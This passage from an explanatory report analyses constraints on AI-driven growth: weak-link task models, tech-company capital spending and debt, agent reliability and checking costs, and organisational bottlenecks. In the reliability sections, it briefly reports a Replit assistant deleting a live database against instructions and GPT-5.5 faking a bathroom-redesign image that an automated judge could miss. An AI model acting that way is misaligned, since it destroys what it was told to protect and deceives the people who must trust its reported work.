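$$\Phi \approx \frac{g_\ell + x/(1-\sigma)}{g_Y}$$

where $x$ is the share of the remaining human tasks that firms automate each year and $g_Y$ is the economy's initial growth rate, including population growth. Above one, growth explodes. With $x$ at 1.7 percent the full calculation gives 0.95, and with $x$ at about 4 percent it gives 2.06. Even at the higher value, the weak links delay the explosion by about 40 years.

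Long-run growth depends on whether any tasks are impossible to automate. If AI did 95 percent of tasks with infinite productivity and people had to do the other 5 percent forever, output would be about 3.6 times as high when $\sigma$ is 0.3. Growth would then slow to the rate at which people get better at their tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5 percent a year. In the slower simulation, economies with and without such tasks follow almost identical paths for about 75 years, so growth statistics would give little early warning that some tasks can't be automated.

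Jones and Tonetti marked the March 2026 version as preliminary, and some of the numbers have changed since. In Jones's May slides, the successive growth rates in the slower simulation are 2.3, 2.6 and 3.0 percent, up from 2.2, 2.5 and 2.9 in the March chart. Growth in the faster simulation reaches 13 percent by 2040, up from about 10. The National Bureau of Economic Research published a newer version of the paper on 23 November 2026.

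Neely (2026) reports in *Automation gains are bounded. Automation failures are not* that making tasks worth 1 percent of GDP ten times as productive would raise output by less than 1 percent, while making them a tenth as productive would cut it by 68 percent. Both numbers fit the production function above if $\sigma$ is about 0.2, which would make the weak-link effect even stronger than in the March paper. These are the immediate effects, before firms find a way around the failure.

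Jones has been on leave from Stanford since the end of June 2026 to work for the AI company Anthropic, according to a note in *AI与我们的经济未来* (2026), a Chinese translation of his journal essay on AI and growth. Anthropic approached him after he had finished the essay.

### Is the list of tasks really fixed?

The blog Bayesian Investor objects that Jones assumes a fixed set of tasks, all of them necessary for production. Firms often drop a task, and they have the most reason to when it is expensive.

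Jones and Tonetti reply that each task on their list is something people have always had to do, and that inventions change how they do it. Farmers first tilled the soil by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now do it with a GPS-guided tractor. In their model, each new method makes labour or capital more productive at the same task. They also point out that adding new tasks to a weak-link model can lower output, because each added task can also hold production back.

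Their example does not entirely answer the objection, since many American farmers now plant crops without tilling. The model still fits if the task is called "preparing the ground" rather than "tilling", but then the list of tasks stays fixed only because economists can always describe the tasks more broadly. Today's lists of tasks are therefore a poor guide to which bottlenecks will last.

### Can innovation target the bottleneck?

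In the simulations, new ideas improve machines at every task. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) argues that firms would instead direct research at the scarce tasks, because improving those would be most profitable. It also suggests adding digital workers to the model, a kind of labour that companies could multiply by investing in AI.

However, past growth already reflects some of this targeting. Jones and Tonetti assume that firms tend to automate the tasks with the highest labour costs first, yet American growth stayed near 2 percent a year for 150 years. If digital workers can do every task, the economy is in the full-automation case that the model already covers. Otherwise, the tasks left to people still hold back output.

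Coey's point about joint production is harder to answer. In the model, a worker with a computer does some tasks alone and leaves others entirely to the machine, so better computers never make people more productive at the tasks they still do. But a nurse who uses AI to spot warning signs may get better at caring for patients without the machine taking over the care. Jones and Tonetti chose the 0.5 percent rate of human improvement by "introspection". If AI raised that rate to, say, 2 percent, long-run growth with some tasks permanently left to people would be four times as fast.

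### Is the past a good guide?

Jones and Tonetti calibrate their model on decades of data that end between 2017 and 2023, before AI could have had much effect. Bayesian Investor argues that machines have since become general learners, whose skills carry over from one task to another, so the old trend no longer holds. Coey doubts that the equation for research will keep its parameters if AI helps scientists combine existing ideas and choose better experiments.

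Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, mainly because the blog's author expects robots to match a typical human at general work around 2030. The author thinks Jones's model would produce similar growth with that assumption, so the production function is not really in dispute. On this view, $\sigma$ hardly matters once people are no longer the weak link, and later constraints will be things like energy. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model by Davidson and colleagues that also allows explosive growth despite bottlenecks, if automation is fast enough.

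The disagreement is therefore largely about $x$, the speed of automation. Jones and Tonetti's data give the optimists a little support, because the automation rate in software has risen substantially over time. But software is 2 percent of GDP, and faster automation there won't necessarily spread to nursing or construction.

Fast progress in AI need not bring explosive growth soon either. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas, who are "extremely bullish" about AI's capabilities, consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They consider 4 to 5 percent a more reasonable baseline, which would still be at least twice the usual American growth rate and about where Jones and Tonetti's faster simulation begins.

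## Capital: money, chips and power

Capital is the first constraint in the claimed order, but "capital constraint" can mean three different shortages. Finance is the money that AI companies and cloud providers, which rent out computing power, raise from profits, lenders and shareholders. Equipment is what they buy with it, including chips, memory, data centres and electricity. Adoption costs are what any other firm must spend to fit AI to its own work before the AI saves it anything. It matters which of the three is short, because a cheaper loan does not help a cloud provider that is waiting for a late data centre.

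### Record spending

Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, spent over $210 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). That figure includes finance leases, which are long-term rentals that accountants treat as purchases. The Financial Times gives $207 billion, according to Finance.ua's Russian-language report *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. Most of the money went on chips and data centres.

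This table combines figures from both, in billions of dollars. Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations bring in minus its capital investment.

| Company | Investment, Q3 2026 | Free cash flow, Q3 2026 | Planned investment, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 75.8 | −33.5 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 51.4 | −9.1 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 45.2 | 18.6 | 170 |
| Meta | 34.9 | −2.1 | 135–145 |

*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) adds the software company Oracle and covers earlier years. The five companies invested $155 billion in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025, and their forecasts for 2026 total about $755 billion, or 2.4 percent of American GDP. Investment in telecommunications peaked at about 1.5 percent of GDP in the late 1990s. The comparison is rough because the 2026 figure covers the companies' worldwide spending and includes things like Amazon's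 warehouses.

Until recently the companies could pay for all this out of their own earnings. In the first nine months of 2025, the four companies in the table earned $144.3 billion more cash from operations than they invested. A year later the surplus was $1.3 billion, according to the Turkish news report *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026). Alphabet and Meta also stopped buying back shares, after spending over $66 billion on buybacks in the same months of 2025.

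### Is money or equipment scarcer?

The companies are now borrowing heavily. The five that Wachter and Wachter track had sold over $370 billion of highly rated American bonds by early November 2026, about a fifth of the whole market, according to the Reuters report *Big Tech drives US corporate bond sales to annual record high*, published in The Standard. Protos' *AI companies rush to borrow cash as stocks crash* (2026) gives a lower figure of at least $214 billion, probably because it covers different companies or kinds of debt.

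The largest companies can still find lenders easily and borrow at modest cost, so finance does not appear to be their binding constraint. When Alphabet sold $25 billion of bonds in August, investors offered to buy about $115 billion (Dina, 2026, *Alphabet raises $25bn in bonds to fund its AI build-out*). Alphabet did have to pay higher interest. The average premium over government bonds for highly rated American technology companies rose from 0.76 percentage points at the end of 2025 to 1.08, according to Bloomberg data in *Νέος πυρετός δανεισμού από τους τεχνολογικούς κολοσσούς για την AI* (Newmoney, 2026). On a $25 billion bond, that increase costs $80 million a year, which is about what Alphabet currently invests every three and a half hours.

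Weaker borrowers pay far more. In October, insuring $100 of Oracle's debt against default cost a record $3.25 a year. For CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, the price passed $10, which suggests that investors see a serious risk of default. Shareholders have become warier too. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13 percent in a day after its third-quarter results, although slower growth in search advertising was part of the reason.

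Microsoft's results give the best evidence that equipment is scarcer than money. In October it cut its planned investment for 2026 from $175 billion to $170 billion because suppliers had delivered capacity late. Its chief financial officer, Amy Hood, told analysts that "we still have demand that exceeds supply" (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). Microsoft had money it could not spend on time, so more finance would not have helped it that quarter. But the cut was only 3 percent of the plan, and sellers like to say that demand exceeds supply.

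Companies also order far ahead, as buyers do when they fear shortages. At the end of September, Alphabet had agreed to buy $924 billion of computing infrastructure, inventory and energy, more than four times its planned investment for 2026.

Data centres and their power supplies take years to build. Meta owns a fifth of two data centre projects in Texas and Louisiana that should cost $41 billion, and it will begin leasing them only in 2028 and 2029. Customers now order computing power by the amount of electricity it uses. Amazon has agreed to supply OpenAI with 2 gigawatts and Anthropic with 5, with supply starting to build up in 2027. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated in February 2026 that the whole industry would build 10 to 15 gigawatts that year.

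None of this shows whether chips, memory, buildings or power are the scarcest kind of equipment. Hourly chip rents would be better evidence. If rents rose while lenders were still competing to lend, equipment would clearly be the bottleneck. Chip companies' share prices are much weaker evidence, and they count against an equipment bottleneck. An index of 30 chip companies lost about a quarter of its value in the second half of 2026, which is consistent with investors expecting the shortage to ease or demand to weaken.

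Equipment seems to have been scarcer than money for the largest companies in autumn 2026, but smaller builders such as CoreWeave may already be short of money. The largest companies could run short too if investment keeps growing faster than their earnings.

### Ordering capacity before the demand arrives

AI companies have to order computing power before they know how much customers will want, because building or reserving a data centre takes one to two years. Amodei explained this problem in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $10 billion a year and had been growing roughly tenfold a year. If that growth continued, revenue would reach $100 billion a year by the end of 2026 and $1 trillion by the end of 2027.

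To prepare for tenfold annual revenue growth, Anthropic would have to commit to $1 trillion of computing a year, or $5 trillion over a five-year contract. If revenue then came to only $800 billion, Amodei said, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy. If revenue grew fivefold a year, it would be just $250 billion.

Another of Amodei's examples, also with invented numbers, helps to show how much a one-year error costs. An AI company pays $100 billion a year for computing. It uses half to serve customers, which brings in $150 billion, and half to train new models. Its profit is $50 billion. Now suppose that the company expected revenue to grow by a factor of *g* in a year, but the growth arrives a year late. Its profit in billions of dollars is then

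$$\frac{150}{g} - 100$$

| Expected growth in a year | Revenue if growth is a year late | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 100 | 0 |
| 2 times | 75 | −25 |
| 3 times | 50 | −50 |
| 10 times | 15 | −85 |

A company that expected growth of 50 percent breaks even, while one that expected tenfold growth loses nearly six times its revenue. In practice, the second company could use its spare computing for research or rent it out, but renting would be hard if the whole industry had also overestimated growth.

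A company that orders too little computing may fall behind its rivals even while it makes a profit. If customers want $225 billion of service from the same $100 billion of computing, the company makes a profit of $125 billion but has only a quarter of its computing left for training. Amodei said that Anthropic had bought enough for strong growth but not for another tenfold increase, and accepted that it might have to turn customers away. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution* (Ma, 2026) contrasts Anthropic's plans with the much larger ones of companies such as Amazon. Amodei accused some unnamed rivals of not understanding the risks they were taking.

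A shortage of computing can result from slow diffusion as well as cause it. Amodei was very confident that extremely capable AI would exist within a few years, and had a hunch that it would take only one or two. He was less sure how long customers would then take to pay trillions of dollars for it, and thought it could be anywhere from one year to five. If companies order less computing in 2026 because they expect slow adoption, there may be too few chips in 2028 even if customers adopt AI quickly. Lenders make similar judgements. Goldman Sachs analysts listed delays in earning money from AI among the main risks to further borrowing.

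Patel objected that if Amodei really expected a "country of geniuses in a data center", he should buy far more computing, because the geniuses would not need to wait for large companies to hire them and could instead start their own companies or do AI research. Amodei replied that each additional dollar of computing adds less to research, and that being wrong by a year would still be fatal. He also pointed out that $10 trillion of computing from mid-2027 "can't be produced". That is a limit on the supply of equipment, so it would hold however confident Anthropic's investors were.

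### Could record spending still be too low?

Capital could be holding AI back despite record investment and eager lenders, because high spending can still fall short of demand. As with savings in Brazil and El Salvador, the amount alone does not show whether capital is scarce, since that also depends on how much investment would be worth making.

Wachter and Wachter assume that companies invest until the last dollar only just pays for itself. They calculate that spending on the scale expected for 2027 makes sense if productivity in the AI sector rises to about 2.7 times its earlier level. That alone would add about 5 percentage points to GDP growth between now and 2030, and further breakthroughs could add as many as 58. These figures are inferred from companies' spending, so they reflect expectations that may be wrong. The calculation would give the same answer if companies were investing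 mainly to keep up with one another. Wachter and Wachter also assume that finance adjusts without friction, so their model cannot show whether finance is a constraint.

The research organisation Epoch AI built a model called GATE to estimate how much investment in AI would be best for society, judged by the value of people's consumption over time. In the model, investment buys computing power and research. More computing power lets AI do more kinds of tasks and more of each, which raises output, and some of the extra output is reinvested in AI.

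Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that the best level of AI investment for 2025 in their model was $25 trillion. That is about a quarter of world output and about 65 times what the five largest investors spent that year. The figure is this large because workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, so if AI could eventually do all their work, getting it sooner would be worth a great deal.

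More realistic assumptions lower the estimated initial investment of 24 percent of world output. If some of the benefits of AI research go to people other than those who pay for it, private investors are less willing to spend, but this hardly changes the estimate. Adding uncertainty about whether AI will ever be able to do more than 30 percent of tasks lowers the estimate to around 15 percent.

These numbers depend on strong assumptions, many of which the technical paper, *GATE* (2025), lists as limitations. The model has a single planner instead of competing companies. Enough computing power eventually automates any task, with no distinction between physical and office work. Building computing capacity quickly is expensive, but the model sets no explicit limits on electricity or chip manufacturing. GATE also seems to assume that tasks can replace each other more easily than Jones and Tonetti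 assume. If its substitution parameter has the usual meaning, its default elasticity is about 0.6, twice theirs.

GATE largely leaves out physical constraints and organisations' ability to absorb AI. Epoch AI acknowledges that AI would need equipment such as robots to replace people in many tasks. The $25 trillion is therefore better read as an estimate of how much capital would be worth investing if there were few other constraints. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), which introduced the model, calls a similar result unrealistic and warns against treating the output as a precise prediction.

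Potlogea and Ho still think the result is some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. They suggest several reasons why actual investment is so much lower than the model's figure, including possible regulation and the unknown cost of robots, but cannot identify the main one. Investors may expect the other constraints to bind. But even a tenth of the model's figure would be more than three times what the five companies planned to spend in 2026, so record spending does not show that capital is no longer a constraint.

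### What an adopting firm has to spend

Most firms don't build data centres, but they may still need to spend a lot before AI saves them money. Svanberg, Thompson and co-authors (2024) found 414 tasks in the American economy that computer vision (AI that interprets images) could at least partly take over. They asked people who do these tasks how accurate a system would need to be, estimated the cost of building one, and compared it with the pay of the workers it would replace. Some of the researchers summarise the study in Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*.

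For example, a bakery might employ five bakers who each cost $48,000 a year and spend about 6 percent of their time checking ingredients. Automating these checks would save about $14,000 a year, much less than a suitable system would cost. A large industrial bakery could spread the same cost over many more workers.

The break-even size depends on the fixed yearly cost of building and maintaining the system, *F*, the yearly saving per baker, *w*, and the cost of running the system for each baker, *c*:

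$$N = \frac{F}{w - c}$$

The saving per baker in the example is \$2,880. If the fixed cost is \$100,000 a year and running the system costs \$880 per baker, the bakery needs at least 50 bakers to break even. Making the system free to run would lower that number to 35. Halving the fixed cost instead would lower it to 25.

In the study, fixed costs made most uses of computer vision unprofitable. Firms could technically automate about 80 percent of the tasks, but only 23 percent, weighted by workers' pay, were worth automating. A firm with 5,000 employees could profitably automate less than a tenth of its vision work. If suppliers sold each system to a whole industry at competitive prices, the share worth automating would rise to as much as 88 percent.

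The small bakery would lose money on the system even with an interest-free loan, so its problem isn't a shortage of finance. Firms that would profit from AI but cannot borrow enough to adopt it do have a finance problem. A survey that counts both cases as "too expensive" would mix up the two problems.

*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) models firms that can automate part of a task. It finds that the cheapest choice is often to automate some of the work and leave the rest to people, because the last improvements in accuracy cost far more than the earlier ones. At the level of individual firms, about 11 percent of the pay for computer-vision tasks is worth automating. This is lower than the earlier 23 percent, but the two studies use different methods, so the difference does not mean that AI has become less useful.

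These costs may be lower for language models, because a firm can often use a general chatbot as it is instead of training its own system. Li and colleagues note that this is good enough for some tasks, but many others need further investment in data, computing or larger models. Nobody seems to have done an equally detailed study of language models yet.

Falling AI prices help less than they seem to. Companies usually charge for language models by the token, a short piece of text. Cheaper tokens lower the running cost, but as the bakery example shows, the fixed cost often matters more. The earlier study also found that each equal increase in the share of tasks worth automating requires AI costs to fall by the same factor. For example, if a tenfold fall in cost made another 10 percent of tasks worth automating, the next 10 percent would need another tenfold fall.

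Newer systems may also use many more tokens. Suppose the price falls from \$10 to \$1 per million tokens. A chatbot that uses 20,000 tokens to answer a question about an insurance claim then costs 2 cents per answer instead of 20. But an AI agent that handles the whole claim in many steps might use 2 million tokens, or \$2 per attempt. If it succeeds half the time, each completed claim costs \$4 on average. The firm's bill per claim has risen twentyfold, from 20 cents to \$4, even though tokens are 90 percent cheaper. The agent may still be worth the money if it replaces an hour of a clerk's work and the chatbot saved only five minutes.

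Whether AI is getting cheaper depends on whether one compares tokens, identical tasks, or the tasks that firms now give it. Meta says its Muse model is "very compute-intensive to run" but expects to make it more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. Even if Meta meets this forecast, the price of a completed task would fall only if Muse did not use correspondingly more computing for each one. The forecast also leaves out the cost of checking Muse's claims for errors.

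## Reliability: how often the work is right, and what checking costs

Cheaper AI saves money only if its work is right, and someone has to check it. Suppose an AI agent, a system that uses tools such as a web browser to carry out jobs with many steps, books a complicated trip correctly in one attempt out of ten. This shows that the agent can do the task, but a travel agency would struggle to use it. Nobody can tell in advance which bookings will be wrong, so someone has to check them all.

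### More than a success rate

Two agents with the same average success rate can be very different to work with. Suppose each completes half of the jobs that a firm gives it. If one agent always succeeds at the same half, the firm can give it those jobs and leave the rest to people. If the other has an even chance at every job, the firm has to check everything. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure this difference by running each task several times and scoring its consistency as

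$$(2p-1)^2$$

where $p$ is the share of runs that succeed. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time.

Predictable failures are easier to manage. Many agents can state how confident they are in their work, and people want those statements to be calibrated, meaning accurate on average. But an agent that claims 90 percent confidence in every answer and is right 90 percent of the time is perfectly calibrated and gives no clue to which answers are wrong. To help people find errors, its confidence has to be higher when it succeeds than when it fails, which Rabanser and colleagues call discrimination. They also test whether an agent copes with harmless changes, such as a customer asking to "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription".

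The size of the worst error matters as well. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review of the field, describes most failures of AI agents as benign and a few as catastrophic. Suppose that 99 failures in 100 cost \$10 to fix and one costs \$100,000. The average failure then costs about \$1,010, almost entirely because of the rare expensive one. Yet a firm would have a 37 percent chance of seeing no expensive failure in its first 100. For this reason Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score. One of their examples is an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions not to.

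### How errors compound

Long jobs give an agent more chances to fail, as extra tasks do in Kremer's O-ring model. If each step succeeds with probability $p$, all $n$ steps succeed with probability $p^n$. With 100 steps and 99 percent success per step, that is

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

To complete 90 percent of such jobs, the agent would need to get about 99.9 percent of the steps right.

The calculation assumes that nobody corrects mistakes. If the agent detects and repairs nine errors out of ten, the error rate per step falls from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, and the whole job succeeds about 90 percent of the time. Developers already build such correction into their systems. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, reports that results improved in tests when a second agent criticised the first agent's work as a demanding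 client would and the first then revised it.

It also assumes that errors are independent, but they tend to cluster in the difficult jobs. Suppose four jobs in five are easy and never go wrong, while in the fifth each step succeeds only 95 percent of the time. The average step still succeeds 99 percent of the time, but the agent now completes 80 percent of its jobs instead of 37 percent.

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found this kind of clustering when it gave GPT-5 tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*).

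Clustering of failures on the same tasks helps on long jobs but makes retries less useful. If every attempt had an independent 50 percent chance, at least one of three attempts would succeed 87.5 percent of the time. Under GPT-5's pattern, where a third of tasks always succeed, a third always fail and a third are mixed, the figure is 62.5 percent if the mixed tasks have even odds. Retrying also requires someone to recognise the successful attempt.

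### The checking rule

Whether an imperfect system is worth using depends largely on what a check costs. Suppose a person can do a task for $H$, an AI attempt costs $a$, and a check that catches every error costs $v$. If the attempt fails, a person does the task after all. With success rate $p$, the average cost is $a + v + (1-p)H$, and this is less than $H$ when

$$p > \frac{a+v}{H}$$

If a person costs \$100 to do a task, an AI attempt costs \$5, and checking each attempt costs \$20, the AI saves money when it succeeds more than 25 percent of the time. If checking costs \$90, it has to succeed more than 95 percent of the time. The same system can therefore save money on one task and lose money on another that it does equally well.

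The threshold stays the same if the firm tries again after each failure, as long as the attempts are independent. The average cost per completed task is then $(a+v)/p$. At 50 percent success with \$20 checks, retrying costs \$50 per task, compared with \$75 if a person takes over after the first failure.

AI adoption can jump long before productivity does, because a small rise in the success rate can make AI the cheaper option. With \$20 checks, the average task costs \$101 with AI at 24 percent success and \$99 at 26 percent, compared with \$100 without AI. A firm that always chooses the cheaper option would go from never using AI for this work to using it every time, yet it would save only 1 percent.

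*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) found that AI's underlying ability improves gradually across many tasks, with little sign of abrupt leaps on a few. The study collected more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers of AI output on over 6,000 text-based tasks. Because firms have different costs, their thresholds for using AI also differ, so use across the economy should rise more smoothly than use at any one firm.

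AI should spread first to work that is easy to check. A bookkeeper can quickly see whether two sets of accounts match, and a programmer can run automatic tests, though reading the code takes longer. Judging a legal argument may take almost as long as writing one. Rabanser and colleagues note that coding assistants spread widely despite their errors because a programmer approves the work before it takes effect. They argue that an agent that succeeds on 90 percent of tasks but fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system.

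Making an AI better at telling which of its results are likely to be wrong can matter more than raising its success rate. Suppose the AI succeeds 90 percent of the time and a check costs \$90. Checking everything brings the average cost per task to \$105, more than having a person do it. But if all the failures fall within the fifth of tasks where the AI reports the least confidence, the firm can check only those, and the average cost falls to \$33.

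### Errors that nobody catches

Real checks miss some errors. If a check catches a share $c$ of them, and each missed one causes a loss of $L$, the average AI error costs $cH + (1-c)L$. Using AI then pays when

$$p > 1 - \frac{H-a-v}{cH+(1-c)L}$$

The table gives the success rate that the AI must exceed when a person costs \$100 and an attempt costs \$5.

| Loss from a missed error | \$20 check that catches 90% of errors | No check |
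|---|---|---|
| \$100 | 25% | 5% |
| \$1,000 | 61% | 91% |
| \$10,000 | 93% | 99% |

A firm does better not to check at all when mistakes are cheap, but when they are expensive it needs a very reliable system even if its checks are fairly good. Robotaxis, whose errors can kill people, are far beyond the last row.

A fair comparison should also include human mistakes. If a person gets the task wrong one time in 50 and each mistake costs \$10,000, the person's average cost per task is \$300, not \$100. The unchecked AI then needs to be right 97 percent of the time instead of 99.

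AI could lower the cost of checking work by doing the checks itself, but so far this works poorly on complex projects. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge, tuned it until its overall pass rate on earlier models matched that of human evaluators, and then tried it on newer models. The judge passed 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.25 percent, so at least 65 percent of the work the judge passed was unacceptable. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a redesigned bathroom. To discover this, a judge has to open the 3D model in professional software, which current agents are bad at.

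Some failures are much easier to see than others. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports that about 36 percent of failed projects in the same set of tests were incomplete, and 18 percent had technical faults such as corrupt or empty files. But 46 percent were of poor quality, which often takes an expert to judge.

### Longer software tasks

METR's time horizon is the best-known attempt to put capability and success rate on one scale. METR times human experts on a set of tasks, runs AI agents on the same tasks, and fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the time the experts needed. A model's 50 percent horizon is the task length, in expert time, at which the curve predicts success half the time. The 80 percent horizon is shorter because the model has to succeed more often. Neither horizon measures how long an AI can work alone.

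*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, found that the 50 percent horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. OpenAI's o3 had a 50 percent horizon of about 110 minutes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, had a horizon of just under an hour at 50 percent and about 15 minutes at 80 percent.

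The newest measurements are the least certain. When METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Estimates of shorter horizons can also change a lot. GPT-5's 50 percent horizon rose from 2 hours 17 minutes to about three and a half hours when METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of tasks. The new estimates generally fell within the old margins of error, which were evidently wide.

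METR also warns against reading an eight-hour horizon as the ability to do a day's work. Its tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and results that a computer can score. The human experts had no background knowledge of each task, so an employee who knows the project would be faster. AI agents also did substantially worse when METR assessed their work as a whole instead of using automatic scores. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as driving and using computer programs, with less robust data, and found similar exponential trends but very different horizons.

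### Whole freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests AI on complete projects that clients had paid freelancers to do. Scale Labs, which developed it with the Center for AI Safety, collected 240 projects from 358 freelancers, including architectural plans, animations, data analysis and music. The freelancers took 28.9 hours per project on average. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and count it as a success if a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good.

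The best agent's score rose from 2.5 percent when the index appeared in October 2025 to 15.8 percent by July 2026. On the leaderboard of 10 November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3 percent, according to *AI maakt nu 41 procent van echte freelanceklussen af* (2026), a Dutch news report by Welingelichte Kringen. The next best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 21.3 percent. The Center for AI Safety describes the trend as a doubling every three months. That fits the figures so far, but it cannot last long because the score cannot exceed 100 percent.

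The typical project in the index cost \$200, so if Fable 5.2 succeeds on 41 percent of such projects, each attempt saves about \$83 of freelance work on average. By the checking rule, a client who pays \$50 per attempt can spend up to about \$33 on checking before losing money. At \$150 per attempt, the client loses money even if checking is free. The center used these amounts as spending limits in its July tests, \$50 for most models and \$150 for Fable 5, so typical costs were probably lower. A client who can judge a logo at a glance might already save money, but one who needs an architect to check a floor plan probably would not.

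The index reveals little about consistency, because a single pass rate cannot show whether a model would succeed on the same projects again. It also leaves out physical work, client conversations and projects that take a long time to evaluate. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on such tests to go along with real usefulness, but argue that even high scores would not show that AI could automate whole professions, since the tasks are well-defined and fairly self-contained.

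On these projects, models are no less likely to succeed at jobs that take people longer. Current models still cannot do some work that is quick for a professional, such as transcribing music, but they finish in minutes some art and code that would take a person hours. Success here therefore depends more on the kind of work than on compounding errors.

Epoch AI ran a more realistic test using its own staff's regular tasks, such as graphic design and planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the criteria on average. An employee who did 65 percent of each assignment would leave somebody else to finish all of them. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models tested in November, including two newer ones, met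 the standard that Epoch expects of its employees.

### How far behind capability is reliability?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that a persistent gap between capability and reliability slows the spread of AI. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* reports that they call this gap a major barrier to building agents that automate real tasks. They think developers often have to learn about failures from real use, which takes time. For example, Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, seemed accurate in the company's internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and produced many false alarms. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep supervising AI because poorly controlled systems would make too many errors to be profitable.

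Direct measurements support part of this argument. Rabanser and colleagues, including Narayanan and Kapoor, tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 general assistant tasks and 26 airline customer service tasks. They ran each task five times, reworded the instructions and made some of the agents' tools fail. Over 24 months, overall reliability improved moderately in customer service and barely at all on the assistant tasks, while accuracy rose much more.

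Progress has been uneven across the parts of the overall score. Newer models are noticeably better calibrated and break fewer rules, but they are hardly more consistent. On the assistant tasks, some of the newest are worse than older ones at telling their successes from their failures. Smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to solve a task.

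The way the consistency score works may be another reason. A model that always fails a task scores 1, and a better model that succeeds half the time scores 0. Some of the missing progress may therefore come from models starting to solve tasks they used to fail every time. A firm still cannot rely on those new successes. But the score would rise again once the models succeeded nearly every time, so a flat score does not show that reliability has stopped improving. The study also covered only two sets of tasks, with one software setup for each.

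The opposing view is that reliability follows capability by a few months to a year. METR finds very similar trends in the 50 and 80 percent horizons and expects the same at higher success rates. If so, the lag can be roughly estimated from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose 80 percent horizon was about a quarter of its 50 percent horizon. At that ratio, the 80 percent horizon needs two doublings to reach the earlier 50 percent horizon, which takes eight months if horizons double every four months and 14 months if they double every seven.

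The same curve can be extended to higher success rates. METR's method assumes that the odds of success fall steadily as task length increases on a logarithmic scale. With these figures, a model with a one-hour horizon at 50 percent success would have the following horizons at higher rates.

| Success rate | Horizon | Lag if horizons double every 4 months | Lag if they double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
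| 80% | 15 minutes | 8 months | 14 months |
| 90% | 7 minutes | 13 months | 22 months |
| 95% | 3 minutes | 17 months | 30 months |
| 99% | 36 seconds | 27 months | 46 months |

The lower rows are much less certain than the top one. METR does not publish a 99 percent horizon because measuring it would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Still, the table suggests that the short lag applies mainly to work that is easy to check or where mistakes are tolerable. Where a firm needs 99 percent success, the lag could be two to four years.

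The remaining failures may also be changing. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, in the newsletter One Useful Thing, concluded from pre-launch use that the model's weaknesses are no longer simple errors or invented facts, though it still fell well behind people in important parts of many tasks. This is one user's impression, but if it is right, checking would be harder, because a reviewer can look up an invented fact more easily than notice poor judgement.

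Neither the tests nor the extrapolation suggests that unreliability will delay AI's use in office work for decades. Narayanan's *AI as Normal Technology* predicts that AI's effects will take decades, but it also cites safety, organisational change, and laws and norms as limits on how fast AI spreads. If that forecast is right, most of the delay probably comes from those other limits.

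## Organisational absorption: reorganising work around a new technology

An AI system can do its task reliably without raising a firm's output. Suppose an insurer passes every claim through four departments. Intake can handle 50 claims a day, assessment 40, legal review 30 and payments 45, so the insurer settles 30 claims a day. If AI doubles assessment capacity to 80, the insurer still settles 30 a day, and the extra claims wait for legal review.

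Now suppose the insurer lets assessors approve small claims themselves, and two claims in three are small. The lawyers review only the remaining third, so they can keep up with 90 claims a day.

| Change | Claims settled per day |
|---|---|
| None | 30 |
| AI for the assessors | 30 |
| New approval rule | 40 |
| Both | 45 |

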